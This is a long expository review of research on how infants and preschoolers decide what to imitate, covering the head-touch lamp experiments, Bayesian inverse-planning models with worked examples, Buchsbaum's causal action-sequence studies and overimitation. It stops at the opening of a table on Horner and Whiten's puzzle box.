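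The infants' movements were also hard to explain by motor resonance. Of the 28 who used their heads, only three touched the lamp with the forehead, as the adult had done. On their first attempt, ten used the mouth, four the nose and three a cheek, and eight came close without touching it. Király and colleagues infer that the infants had adopted the goal of touching the lamp with the head and used whatever movement they could manage to reach it. They therefore call this emulation of the goal, not imitation of the movement. The mouth touches should be interpreted with some caution, since infants of this age put all sorts of objects in their mouths.

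A second experiment tested whether infants were performing for the adult. A week after a hands-free demonstration, 9 of 13 infants used their heads when the adult was in the room, and 9 of 18 did so when only a parent was. This difference was not significant, so infants did not need her as an audience, although her presence may have had a moderate effect. Communicative cues alone were not enough. When the adult addressed the infants but stopped about two centimetres short of the lamp, leaving it dark, only 1 of 14 used the head. Paulus and colleagues also found that infants rarely copy an action with no effect, so this result doesn't favour one theory over the other.

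The evidence that infants need to be addressed is less clear than the evidence that the two situations differed in some way. Thirteen of the 35 infants whom the adult ignored used their heads, compared with none of the 24 comparison infants in Meltzoff's original experiment, so infants can evidently learn the action without being addressed. In the most direct comparison, among infants who saw free hands, 11 of the 17 who were addressed used their heads, compared with 5 of the 17 who were ignored (two-tailed p ≈ 0.08).

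Besides getting no eye contact, the ignored infants were farther away and had a parent to play with, and the adult put on the blanket without first complaining of the cold. If infants need that complaint to understand why her hands are occupied, the contrast could have disappeared without it, even if they were reasoning about her in both situations.

### Could an infant reason about reasons?

In *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?*, Paulus (2012) argues that the dispute over conditions is unnecessary. He says an infant can copy rationally only if she can judge what another person is able to do, relate that person's body to her own, and think about what the person could have done instead. He argues that infants have none of these abilities. If they lack even one, some simpler process must produce the results.

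The evidence on children's ability to judge what others can do comes from tasks in which they choose a helper. Paulus and a colleague asked children, for example, whether a tall or a short person should fetch something from a high cupboard, or whether a one-handed or a two-handed person should carry a two-handled basket. Children succeeded from about age three, but two-and-a-half-year-olds had difficulty.

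An infant watching the lamp only has to notice that hands gripping a blanket won't press anything, which is much simpler than comparing two people or planning how to get help. Langeloh describes research in which even 4-month-olds' pupils widened when someone ate in an inefficient way, depending on whether an obstacle was present. Wider pupils may indicate only surprise, but the infants were responding to a constraint on another person's action.

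Paulus finds it puzzling that chimpanzees copy selectively but fail similar tests. In five experiments, chimpanzees did not reliably beg from the person whose limbs were free to pass them food. He concludes that selective copying must have a simpler cause. But the same results could mean that choosing a helper requires more than selective copying does. If so, a two-year-old's failure to choose the right helper is weak evidence of what a 14-month-old understands about the lamp.

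His evidence on the body comes from a sticker task. Children watched someone put stickers on parts of another person's body and then tried to put stickers in the same places on themselves. At 20 months they were right about 20% of the time, and at 30 months between 35% and 50%. But finding a precise spot on your own body is harder than telling your head from your hands, and 14-month-olds who copy the head touch have already matched the adult's head to their own. Paulus would attribute that match to an automatic link between seeing and doing, but reasoning could still determine whether the infant acts on it.

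Thinking about what someone could have done is the hardest of the three requirements to dismiss. In one experiment, children saw a ball roll down a tube with two exits and then had to say whether it could have gone anywhere else. Guessing would have given 50% correct answers. Five- and six-year-olds were correct on 83% of trials, but three- and four-year-olds on only 66%. If children that age struggle with this question, it seems odd to assume that infants think the adult could have used her hands.

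However, the four-year-olds had to give a verbal answer to a question about a past event. An infant may need only an expectation that a person with free hands will use them, and some response when the person doesn't. Vanderelst and Winfield developed a program for humanoid robots that does something similar. The robot plans how it would reach the goal under the demonstrator's constraints, compares the effort its plan would take with the effort of the action it saw, and copies intermediate steps if the difference is large. The robot has to plan from someone else's position, which Vanderelst and Winfield call the most demanding ability in their model, but it doesn't have to answer questions about events that didn't happen. The program shows that selective copying can depend on another agent's constraints without explicit thought about alternatives, though it isn't evidence that infants copy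 this way.

None of the three premises therefore rules out a modest form of reasoning in infants, although together they make a rich form unlikely. Paulus also objects, more convincingly, that calling something a principle of rational action names an ability without explaining how infants exercise it.

### Combining the explanations

Norbert Zmyj and David Buttelmann now combine posture and reasons, which they once treated as rival explanations. In the model they proposed in *An integrative model of rational imitation in infancy* (2013), which Langeloh sets out in detail, motor resonance explains why infants copy at all. Seeing a familiar movement, or one made of familiar parts such as bending forward, automatically prompts the infant to do the same. A slower evaluation of the adult's goal, constraints and communicative cues can then block the response. If the adult used her head only because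 her hands were occupied, the infant suppresses the urge to copy and uses a hand. If the adult's hands were free, the infant may copy her because the infant suspects that the odd method has some advantage.

The combination accounts for results that neither explanation can account for alone. Resonance explains why infants rarely copied an adult with her hands in the air, and evaluation explains why they rarely copied one whose hands were tied to the table. The combination fits Beisert and colleagues' familiarisation condition less well. The adult's hands were off the table and she had an obvious constraint, so both processes should have reduced copying, yet 11 of 15 infants copied her. The result with the lamp that needed no hand support is also hard to explain, because evaluation should still have produced a difference.

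Langeloh tested one component of the model by recording the brain activity of 12- to 14-month-olds. Infants watched videos of adults whose hands were free or restrained, followed by pictures of the adults turning on a lamp or a sound box with a hand or the head. The infants' brain responses to the head touch depended on whether the adult's hands had been free, which suggests that they expected an unconstrained adult to use a hand. The adults never made eye contact, so infants seem to form this expectation without communicative cues. The recordings don't show whether this expectation affects what infants copy.

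An experiment that separates all four explanations would have to change one thing at a time. Suppose an adult sits with both hands on the table beside the lamp and a cloth band around each wrist. For some infants the bands are tied down, and she tugs at them but can't lift her hands. For others the bands are loose, and she lifts her hands and puts them back. All the infants spend five minutes getting used to the bands before she lights the lamp with her head. She addresses half of the infants and ignores the rest, from the same seat and at the same distance. She also addresses two extra groups, both of which see her with loose bands. One of these groups sees her with her hands in the air, and the other sees smileys on the table.

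| Comparison | Reasons | Posture | Attention | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied or loose, infant addressed | Less copying when tied | No difference | No difference | Less copying when tied |
| Tied or loose, infant ignored | Less copying when tied | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Loose, hands on table or in the air | No difference | Less copying in the air | No difference if infants are used to the sight | No difference |
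| Loose, with or without smileys | No difference | No difference | Less copying with smileys | No difference |

Zmyj and colleagues' videos of tied hands came close to the comparison in the top row, but the restraints were conspicuous and appeared in only one condition. Giving both groups the same bands would fix that. Sample size is a bigger obstacle. If the true difference is again about 29 points, showing that it disappears when the adult ignores the infant would take about 100 infants in each of the four main groups, roughly five times as many as Gellén and Buttelmann tested.

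## Inverse planning: working back from an action to its goal

Paulus objected that the principle of rational action describes an ability without explaining how infants use it. Cognitive scientists have since turned the principle into a calculation. A planner starts with a goal and works out what to do. An observer can reverse this, starting with what a person did and working out which goals, beliefs and constraints would have led her to do it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum named this reversal in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). Computer scientists use a closely related method, inverse reinforcement learning, to infer what an agent wants from its behavior.

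### Reversing a choice

The calculation needs a model of how people choose. Inverse planning assumes that they usually take their best option but sometimes don't. If a person has goal g and is in situation s, the probability that she takes action a is

P(a given g, s) = exp(β × U(a)) / sum of exp(β × U(a′)) over every available action a′

U(a) is the utility of the action, which is the value of what it achieves for her minus the effort it takes. The function exp raises e (about 2.718) to the power in brackets. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities of all her options add up to one. β (beta) sets how reliably she picks the best option. When β is zero she picks at random, and when it is high she almost always picks the best option.

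The observer then applies Bayes' rule to get from the action back to the goal:

P(g given a, s) = P(a given g, s) × P(g given s) / sum of the same product over every possible goal

The prior is P(g given s), and the likelihood, P(a given g, s), comes from the choice formula.

The same step works for anything else that would influence the choice. An infant watching the adult use the lamp can tell that the adult wants light, but the infant doesn't know how the lamp works. If the adult does know, the adult's choice of method is evidence about the lamp. Baker and colleagues assumed that the agent always knew its surroundings, so the observer had to infer only its goal. Shafto, Goodman and Frank (2012) use the approach in *Learning from others* to describe how a learner finds out about the world by watching someone who knows more.

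### The lamp in numbers

Nobody has measured what a head touch costs in the eyes of a 14-month-old, so every number in this example is invented. Suppose the infant considers two hypotheses. Either any touch lights the lamp, or only the head does. Lighting it is worth 5, a hand touch costs 1, a head touch costs 3, and β is 1. When the adult's hands are free, the choice formula gives these probabilities:

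| How the lamp works | Adult's action | Utility | exp(utility) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any touch lights it | Hand | 5 − 1 = 4 | 54.6 | 0.88 |
| Any touch lights it | Head | 5 − 3 = 2 | 7.4 | 0.12 |
| Only the head lights it | Hand | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Only the head lights it | Head | 5 − 3 = 2 | 7.4 | 0.95 |

Suppose the infant starts out giving a probability of 0.30 to the hypothesis that only the head works. After she sees the adult use her head, the probability is

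(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.12 × 0.70) ≈ 0.77

If the adult is holding a blanket, she can only use her head or leave the lamp alone. Under both hypotheses, the head touch has a utility of 2 and doing nothing has a utility of zero, so the probability of the head touch is 0.88. The infant therefore learns nothing about the lamp from the head touch, and her probability stays at 0.30.

She still has to choose her own action. Her hands are free, and we can assume her costs are the same as the adult's. At 0.77, a hand touch has a 23% chance of working, so its expected utility is 0.23 × 5 − 1, or about 0.15. The head touch is worth 2, so she should copy it. At 0.30, the hand touch is worth 0.70 × 5 − 1 = 2.5, so she should use her hand. Gergely and colleagues found this difference.

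The value of β determines how surprising an inefficient action is. If β were 0.5, the infant would expect more random behaviour and reach only 0.57 after seeing free hands, compared with 0.96 if β were 2.

These two hypotheses cannot explain why nine infants in the original experiment lit the lamp by hand and then used their heads anyway. Explaining this requires a third hypothesis, such as that any touch works but people are supposed to use their heads. If following the custom is worth an extra 3, an adult with free hands uses her head with probability 0.73, about six times the probability without the custom. Seeing the head touch therefore also raises the probability of a custom, and finding that a hand lights the lamp doesn't rule it out. This is close to the explanation Király and colleagues proposed, but it also shows how easily a modeller can add a hypothesis to fit an awkward result.

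### How this differs from copying common actions

The 18-month-olds Tomasello describes often completed what an adult had tried and failed to do. An inverse planner looks for the goal that would make the adult's movements likely, so it can infer a goal the adult never reached. A simpler learner that counted people's actions and copied the most frequent one would have trouble with a failed attempt, because there is no successful action to count.

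Counting is also misleading when the other person wants something different. An adult who wants the lamp to stay dark might rest her hands on it freely but keep her head well away. An infant who wants the lamp lit would fail if she copied the adult. But if she knew what the adult wanted, she could infer that heads light the lamp and hands do not, and touch it with her head.

An inverse planner can also learn a lot from one observation. A single head touch took the infant in the example from 0.30 to 0.77, although she must have seen people touch things with their hands thousands of times. (The adult in the real experiment did it three times. Three independent choices would take the infant above 0.99, but a person who has just used her head probably doesn't decide afresh each time.)

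Shafto and colleagues give a neater example using a box with two buttons and a light. Bob presses both buttons and the light comes on. Beforehand, it is equally likely that button A is enough, that button B is enough, or that the light needs both. If Bob pressed buttons at random, each possibility still has a probability of 1/3. But suppose Bob knows how the box works and wants the light on. If the light needs both buttons, he has to press both. If one is enough, he could press just that one or both, so he presses both with probability 1/2. The probability that the light needs both is then 1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2.

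The probability that the light needs both buttons rises further if Bob is teaching. If the light needed only button A, pressing A alone would make a learner certain of this, while pressing both would lead her to give the truth a probability of only 1/3. Bob would therefore press A alone with probability 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4 and both with probability 1/4. A learner who realises this and sees him press both concludes that the light needs both buttons with probability 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. If teacher and learner keep reasoning about each other, this probability approaches one.

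On this account, the child can infer from communicative cues that she is watching a teacher. But Bob's action is informative even when he ignores the learner. By the same reasoning, the blanket should have some effect on infants' imitation even when the adult ignores them. Király and colleagues found no such effect, although their groups were too small to rule out a modest one.

Some evidence suggests that children reason this way about teachers. Shafto and colleagues describe experiments that Shafto, Elizabeth Bonawitz and others had run using a toy with many parts. An adult pulled a knob and the toy squeaked. If she was teaching, children should infer that squeaking is all the toy does, because a good teacher would have shown them anything else it did. Children who had been taught explored less and discovered fewer of the toy's other functions than children who saw the adult make it squeak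 by accident. They also explored less than children who saw her do it on purpose without teaching them.

### Comparing the models with people

The detailed numerical tests have used adults. Baker and colleagues showed members of MIT's participant pool animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three letters. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each letter was to be the goal. In the model, each step carried a penalty of 1, or about 1.4 if it was diagonal, until the dot reached its goal.

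The most informative animations had a wall with a gap. When the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, participants rated letter A nearly twice as likely as letter B to be its goal, even when the dot's latest moves fitted both equally well. A dot heading for B would have had a shorter route through the gap. Participants had therefore considered a route the dot didn't take, just as infants in the lamp experiment must consider an action the adult didn't take.

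Baker and colleagues tested three versions of inverse planning, each with different assumptions about goals. They also tested a simple rule that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards. In a second experiment, participants judged what the dot's goal had been earlier in its path. In a third, participants predicted its route from a new starting point. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

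| Assumption about the goal | Current goal (16 adults) | Earlier goal (16 adults) | Future route (23 adults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only (simple rule) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule nearly matched the best model in the first experiment because the two made similar predictions for most of the animations. The rule did much worse when people had to predict a new route. Overall correlations can therefore be a poor guide to whether people reason about goals, and cases where the theories make different predictions are much more informative.

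Recent studies have also examined when people choose to watch someone else at all. For *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) recruited 222 American adults with a mean age of 37 to play a treasure hunt. To pass a barrier, a player often needed an amulet that only one of several wizards held. A computer-controlled character knew which wizard had it but might be after a different treasure. On each turn, the player could watch the character take one step for a small penalty or make her own move for a larger one.

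The model infers the character's goal and knowledge from the character's steps, predicts what further steps might reveal, and keeps watching only if that information is worth the points spent watching. Its predictions of how long people would watch correlated at 0.83 with how long they did watch. People spent 77.4 points per game on average, and the model spent 76.7. A version that inferred goals but ignored the points spent watching spent 78.9, and a version that took points into account but did not infer goals spent 83.7. People also adjusted to the layout. On one map they watched for about three steps, but they watched for seven when the researchers added two more wizards, which kept the character's destination unclear for longer.

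Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, ran four further experiments with 321 American adults, with mean ages between 41 and 45, and analysed data from 298 of them. Correlations were between 0.90 and 0.95. On a stricter measure, which also penalises a model for getting the absolute amount of watching wrong, the full model scored 0.89 and no reduced version scored above 0.21.

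In the last of these experiments, players could watch an expert who knew where the amulet was or a novice who had to try the wizards one by one. Players watched the expert when there were many wizards, but when there were few and the novice stood near one, they watched the novice, because its next move would show whether it had found the amulet. A rule of always following the expert would not produce this switch.

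However, this comparison is a weaker test of inverse planning than it appears, because the alternatives were versions of the full model with parts removed, not the best rules a sceptic could devise. The 2026 version without goal inference, for example, decides once at the start whether to watch until the character first reaches a wizard. A simple rule of watching only until the character turns towards a particular wizard might do much better. In all four experiments, people also watched and moved more than the full model predicted.

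The evidence for infants is much thinner. An earlier paper, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005), shows that inverse planning reproduces the direction of several inferences that infants make, but its numerical test again used adults. Adults who can plan several moves ahead in a game may handle the lamp quite differently from a 14-month-old.

### Objections

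Inverse planning can take an enormous amount of computation. The observer has to work out what a person would do under every possible goal, and under every possible set of beliefs if those are also unknown. In *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2014) treat the general problem as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problems grow. They look for restrictions that would make it manageable. Ying and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty because their game was small enough for them to list every combination of goal and belief and store the results in advance. The lamp example needs only a few lines of arithmetic because someone has already reduced the infant's possible explanations to two.

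The choice formula is also a crude account of error because it treats mistakes as random departures from the best action. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) points out that people also pursue mistaken goals and follow bad plans, which random noise does not capture. An infant may need to distinguish an adult who turns on the lamp with her head for a good reason from one who misunderstands how the lamp works.

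Researchers can adjust the costs as well as the priors, which is a more serious problem for the infant research. With the other numbers in the lamp example unchanged, the infant copies selectively only if her prior for "only the head works" is between about 0.08 and 0.40. Below that range she should use her hand in both conditions, and above it she should use her head in both. But no prior would make her copy more when the adult's hands were occupied than when they were free.

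Baker and colleagues' best fits used a β of 2 in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5 in the third, along with different assumptions about goals. They guarded against overfitting by testing each model on data they had not used to fit it, and they found that a range of values worked nearly as well. They also calculated, without using people's ratings, which assumption about goals best explained the dots' movements in each experiment, and it was the same one that best matched the ratings. Ying and colleagues went further in 2026 by setting every parameter in advance and using the same values in all four experiments. Nobody has done this for the head-touch task, where researchers would have to measure what infants expect of a new lamp and how much effort they need to touch it with their heads.

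Even a close match doesn't show that people perform the calculation. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated learners that searched a grid for rewards, at first alongside an expert. Some learners raised the value they assigned to any move they saw the expert make, without inferring anything about its goals. They soon earned as much as the expert, and their estimates of which moves were worthwhile ended up closer to the expert's than those of learners working alone. So knowledge that looks inferred can come from copying combined with trial and error. However, the learners wanted the same rewards as the expert, and the study included no human data and no inverse planner for comparison.

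### What is computed and how

Defenders of inverse planning reply that it describes what the mind computes, not how. The vision scientist David Marr drew this distinction between the problem a system solves and the steps it uses to solve it. A pocket calculator and a child counting on her fingers both add, but by different steps. Similarly, an infant could reach roughly the conclusions that Bayes' rule recommends without representing a probability or listing every goal. Baker and colleagues leave open whether people apply a theory of how others behave or imagine what they would do in the other person's place, and their equations fit either account.

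This reply answers much of the objection about computation, because a shortcut may give nearly the right answer in the situations people usually meet. But it also limits what researchers can prove with the models, because the claim that children work out an adult's reasons is partly a claim about the mental process children use.

Even if this reply is accepted, some results still conflict with the model's predictions. The calculation for free hands should apply to an adult who holds her empty hands in the air, yet infants rarely copied her in Paulus and colleagues' experiment. The model also does not explain why infants in Beisert and colleagues' experiment copied more once they were used to the blanket. A modeller could fit both results by changing the costs or constraints, but would need a separate measurement to justify the change.

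## How children decide which steps of a sequence to copy

In *Children's imitation of causal action sequences*, Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011) invented a toy for preschoolers and controlled everything the children saw it do. They therefore had less need to guess the children's expectations than a researcher modeling the lamp task. They also replaced the single action with a sequence of three. An adult squishes the toy, pulls its handle and shakes it, and it plays music. The music might have required all three actions, only the last two, or only the shake.

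Seeing several demonstrations might show a child which steps are necessary when a single one can't. Buchsbaum and colleagues give the example of someone who wipes her hands before making a peanut butter sandwich. If you watch her once, you might think the wiping is part of the recipe. After a few sandwiches, you notice that she always turns the jar lid anticlockwise but only sometimes wipes her hands.

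### The model

The three actions, in order, are A, B and C. The model treats the whole sequence and its endings as possible causes of the music, so ABC, BC and C are candidates but AB is not. A hypothesis is a set of up to five candidates, because a toy may work in more than one way. Under each hypothesis, any sequence in the set always starts the music, and nothing else does.

The likelihood is therefore 1 if the hypothesis matches what the toy did and 0 if it doesn't, so one contrary demonstration eliminates a hypothesis. If the adult performs DBC and the toy stays silent, the hypotheses DBC, BC and C are all eliminated.

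The prior combines two expectations. One is that a toy has few causes. The other is that a cause includes most of what the adult did, since adults don't usually bother with useless actions, which is the principle of rational action again. In the model, a sequence of n actions is a cause with probability

1 / [1 + ((1 − q) / q) × exp(−k × (n − 2))]

A low q favours hypotheses with few causes, and a high k favours those with longer causes. The prior for a hypothesis is proportional to the product of two sets of terms: the probability of being a cause for each sequence it includes, and one minus that probability for each sequence it leaves out. Values of q = 0.1 and k = 1.4 fitted the children's behaviour best. They give a three-action sequence a 31% chance of being a cause, a two-action sequence 10% and a single action 3%.

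The model assumes that the child chooses what to do by picking a hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability, then performing one of its causes at random. If she is 60% sure that BC is the only cause, she picks that hypothesis and performs BC about 60% of the time, rather than always going with her best guess.

### How two demonstrations can rule out a step

Suppose for simplicity that exactly one sequence makes the toy play music. With k at 1.4, each extra action makes a sequence about four times as likely to be that cause, so ABC, BC and C start with weights of 16, 4 and 1. After the adult performs ABC and the music plays, their probabilities are 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21, or 76%, 19% and 5%. A child who has seen only this should usually copy all three actions.

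The adult then performs DBC, and the music plays again. ABC can't be the only cause, because the toy has now played without A, and DBC can't be either, because the toy played earlier without D. That leaves BC and C, with weights of 4 and 1, so BC has a probability of 80%. The child should drop the first action, although she has never seen anyone perform BC by itself. If the toy had stayed silent after DBC, she would have had to conclude that all of ABC was necessary.

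The full model's predictions are more evenly spread, because ABC and DBC could be two separate ways to start the music. After the same two demonstrations, it predicts that children will choose BC 34% of the time, ABC and DBC 28% each, and C 9%.

### What preschoolers copied

Buchsbaum and colleagues tested 81 children aged 41 to 70 months, with 27 in each of three conditions. The toys were a rubbery ball and a stuffed toy with rings and tabs. The experimenter said she knew the toy played music but hadn't played with it yet and didn't know how to make it go. She then tried five sequences, each twice, and acted pleased when the music played and disappointed when it didn't.

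| Condition | Sequences followed by music | Sequences followed by silence |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | ABC (three of the five) | DEC, EDC |
| BC | ABC, DBC, EBC | ADC, AEC |
| C | ABC, ADC, DBC, AEC, EBC | None |

On the child's turn, the toy played as soon as she first performed C, whatever she had done before. The researchers analysed only her actions up to that point.

| Condition | Full successful sequence | BC only | C only | Something else |
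|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 20 (74%) | 1 (4%) | 2 (7%) | 4 (15%) |
| BC | 10 (37%) | 7 (26%) | 0 | 10 (37%) |
| C | 8 (30%) | 0 | 8 (30%) | 11 (41%) |

Children shortened the sequence more often when the evidence suggested that the first action was unnecessary. The proportions of full and shortened sequences differed significantly between the ABC and BC conditions (p < 0.05). The C condition tested whether children in the BC condition might have produced BC while trying things at random, confused by having seen three different sequences work. Children in the C condition saw the same actions, but none produced BC.

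The model's predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.93, but Buchsbaum and colleagues chose q and k to fit these same results, which makes the correlation less impressive. The model was also inaccurate in two conditions. In the ABC condition, it predicts that about 22% of children will perform BC, since nothing they saw ruled it out, but only one child did. In the C condition, among children who copied a demonstrated sequence or one of the shortened ones, it predicts that around 30% will perform C alone, but half did. The model does better in the BC condition, where it predicts an almost even split between full and shortened sequences and the children divided ten to seven.

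Almost a third of the children did something else, such as combining the actions in a new order, and the reported fit appears to leave these children out. Buchsbaum and colleagues regard some of this behavior as exploration, which would make sense for a child who is unsure how a toy works. But the model doesn't include exploration, because every action in it is an attempt to start the music with a sequence the child already thinks might work.

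The scoring is also less clear-cut than it appears in the table. In the BC condition, the music played after every sequence containing B and after no others. A child might reasonably have thought B alone caused the music, tried it, heard nothing and then tried C. The study would have scored her as having inferred BC.

### Would a simpler rule do?

A child could get much of this right without weighing hypotheses, by copying the actions that came before the music every time. Those are all three actions in the ABC condition, B and C in the BC condition, and C in the C condition. Buchsbaum and colleagues predicted and found these differences between conditions.

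The rule doesn't account for every child, because ten children in the BC condition and eight in the C condition copied a full sequence. But a mixture in which just under half of the children follow the rule and the rest copy some sequence that worked fits the first experiment better than the Bayesian model does, leaving out the children who did something else. The sum of squared errors is about 0.03 for the mixture and 0.115 for the model (lower is better). The comparison is a bit unfair, since it is easy to devise a mixture after seeing the data, and this one doesn't explain why a particular child would follow one rule or the other. Still, explaining the results of this experiment doesn't require Bayesian inference.

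The two accounts would make different predictions if the adult also performed BC alone and the toy stayed silent. The rule would still select BC, because B and C came before the music every time it played. In the model, that one failure would eliminate BC, so the model predicts that children would copy a full sequence.

Simpler rules based on counting explain children's copying less well. Hooppell (2007), in *Judicious imitation*, reports three studies that she also published with Laura Schulz and a colleague in 2008. Toddlers and preschoolers copied an action more faithfully if it had worked every time than if it had worked only sometimes, even when both actions had produced the effect the same number of times. An action that worked four times out of four has produced as many effects as one that worked four times out of eight, so a child who only counted successes would copy both equally.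 The third study suggests that preschoolers also cared whether the action was a reliable means to the adult's goal, not just whether the adult reached it.

When an action worked only some of the time, children tended to vary what they did. Hooppell suggests that this could help them learn about causes. An unreliable action may be missing a step, which children could find by trying variations. Her findings support the 2011 model's assumption that children expect causes to work every time. They also show a limit of the model. It cannot represent a cause that works half the time, so an action that succeeds once and fails once contradicts all of its hypotheses.

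Children also don't copy a step just because most people perform it. Evans (2018) varied how many demonstrators performed a causally irrelevant action in front of children aged four to six. The children tended to follow the majority, but not when the majority performed the irrelevant action.

### When the adult is teaching

The experimenter in the first experiment claimed not to know how the toy worked, so Buchsbaum and colleagues model her choice of actions as random. For a teacher, they multiply the likelihood by the probability that the teacher would have chosen those actions if the hypothesis were true, as Shafto and colleagues did for Bob and his two buttons.

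The effect is clearest with a single demonstration of ABC. This example still assumes one cause, and also that the teacher shows only sequences that work. If all three actions are necessary, she has to show ABC. If BC is enough, showing ABC would leave the learner 19% sure of the truth, while showing BC would leave the learner 80% sure. The teacher therefore shows ABC with probability 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.80), or about 0.19. If C is enough, the probability is about 0.04. Multiplying the weights of 16, 4 and 1 by these probabilities raises the probability that all three actions are necessary from 76% to 95%.

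If the music has only one cause, seeing both ABC and DBC work proves that A is unnecessary, whoever performs them. The teacher makes a difference in the BC condition only because the music may have several causes. If she knew that BC was enough, she would have had little reason to put a different action before it each time, so ABC, DBC and EBC may be three separate ways to start the music.

The second experiment tested this with 27 new children, aged 44 to 62 months. They saw the same demonstrations as the BC group, but the experimenter said she would show them how the toy worked, and she reacted to each result as if she had expected it.

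| Demonstrator | Full successful sequence | BC only | C only | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said she didn't know how the toy worked | 10 (37%) | 7 (26%) | 0 | 10 (37%) |
| Said she would show how it worked | 14 (52%) | 0 | 0 | 13 (48%) |

Buchsbaum and colleagues kept the parameters q and k at their earlier values, so the model's predictions were not fitted to these results. The correlation between the predictions and the children's behavior was 0.99, but a correlation that high is easy to get when every child who copied did the same thing. A model that predicted 80% full sequences and 20% BC would have had a correlation of 0.97 across the three kinds of copying.

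None of the children taught this way shortened the sequence, compared with 7 of 27 in the other experiment (p = 0.01). More of them copied the full sequence, 14 compared with 10, but that difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.4). The experiment therefore gives better evidence that teaching discourages children from leaving steps out than that it makes them copy everything. Both comparisons are between separate experiments, and the researchers did not randomly assign children to a demonstrator.

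Both experimenters talked to the child throughout, so being spoken to cannot by itself explain the difference. But the experimenters differed in what they said as well as in what they knew. The one who didn't know how the toy worked had suggested that she and the child could "try some things" together, which children may have taken as permission to experiment.

The rule of copying what always comes before the music predicts no difference between the two demonstrators, since the toy did the same things in both cases. A second simple rule, to copy everything a teacher shows, could account for the difference. An experiment could distinguish this rule from an inference about the teacher's choices by giving her an obvious reason for an unnecessary step, such as saying that she always squishes a toy first for luck. This reason would play the same role as the blanket in the head-touch experiment.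 Children who consider why she chose the squish should then be more willing to leave it out, while children who copy everything should not.

### Monkeys and toddlers

In the preprint *Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information*, Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues (2025) simplified the task to two actions and tested 39 children aged three to five and 21 capuchin monkeys. A demonstrator performed action A and then action B, and a reward appeared. The researchers varied whether A could plausibly have helped produce the reward, and whether the demonstrator seemed to be acting unknowingly, on purpose, or for the learner's benefit.

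Children who saw a teaching demonstration copied both actions, even when one of them, A, was implausible. They were less likely to copy an implausible A if the demonstrator acted on purpose but ignored them. This suggests one explanation of overimitation, which is copying steps that visibly contribute nothing to the result. A child may reason that a helpful teacher wouldn't have included the step without a reason.

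The capuchins also learned from the demonstrations, and their copying depended on both the plausibility of A and the demonstrator's communicative cues. The claimed difference between the species is that only children may interpret these cues as a sign of teaching. This conclusion depends on comparing the animals' choices with several Bayesian models. A monkey could respond to eye contact for other reasons, for instance because it watches more closely when someone looks at it.

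Toddlers also differed from preschoolers. Tecwyn, Seed and Buchsbaum (2020), in *Sensitivity to Ostension is Not Sufficient for Pedagogical Reasoning by Toddlers*, gave the same task to 42 children aged 18 to 30 months. A demonstrator performed two actions, such as spinning a dial and then pulling a lever, and a sticker came out, though only the second action was necessary. Each toddler saw her perform the first action on the box that gave the sticker in one session and on a separate box in another. The demonstration had three versions. In one, the demonstrator was reading a clipboard and didn't notice the sticker. In another, she watched what she was doing but ignored the child. In the teaching version, she made eye contact, called the child by name and told the child to look.

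Toddlers copied the first action less when it was on the separate box (p < 0.001), so they had some sense of which causes were plausible. The demonstrator's behaviour had no reliable effect (p = 0.30). Overall, the toddlers performed the first action before 12% of the stickers they obtained, compared with 67% for the three- to five-year-olds. Tecwyn and colleagues conclude that reasoning about a teacher's choices takes more than noticing communicative cues, and may also require an understanding of other minds that develops later.

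That interpretation is reasonable, but the modelling hardly favours it. The best-fitting model described a learner who distinguishes purposeful actions from unknowing ones but ignores teaching. A model of a learner who takes teaching into account fitted almost as well. The difference was 0.92 on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises complexity, and statisticians usually treat a difference below 2 as too small to choose between models. The experiment also did not separately check whether these toddlers noticed the cues. Tecwyn and colleagues instead rely on earlier studies, including some in which toddlers copied a method more when the adult addressed them.

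Those earlier studies used single actions, as did Király and colleagues when they found that being addressed mattered to 14-month-olds. Toddlers may find it unlikely that a result needs two steps. In the best-fitting model, they began with a 93% expectation that one action would be enough. Adding such an expectation did not improve the fit for preschoolers. The procedure may have strengthened the toddlers' expectation, because in an earlier session every toddler had watched an adult get a sticker with one action and had then worked the box at least five times.

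## Overimitation: copying steps that do nothing

Overimitation is the hardest case for the claim that children copy by inference. A preschooler who copies a useless step because a teacher included it may be reasoning sensibly about the teacher. But many children still copy the step when they can see that it does nothing, the adult has left the room, and they know they can get the reward any way they like, which is harder to explain as good reasoning.

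### The transparent box

In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) used a puzzle box with one hole in the top, under a bolt, and another in the front, behind a small door. The experimenter tapped the bolt, removed it and pushed a metal rod into the top hole, where it hit a barrier and had no effect. She then opened the door, pushed the rod into the front hole and pulled out a reward. The box came in two versions, an opaque one that hid what the rod did inside and a clear one in which the barrier was visible.

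The learners were 12 chimpanzees aged two to six years at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged 41 to 59 months from nurseries in Scotland. They saw three demonstrations before their first turn with each box and one more before each of the next two turns. The table gives the median share of rod insertions that went into the useless top hole.

| Learners | First box | Opaque box | Clear box |
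|---|---|---|---|
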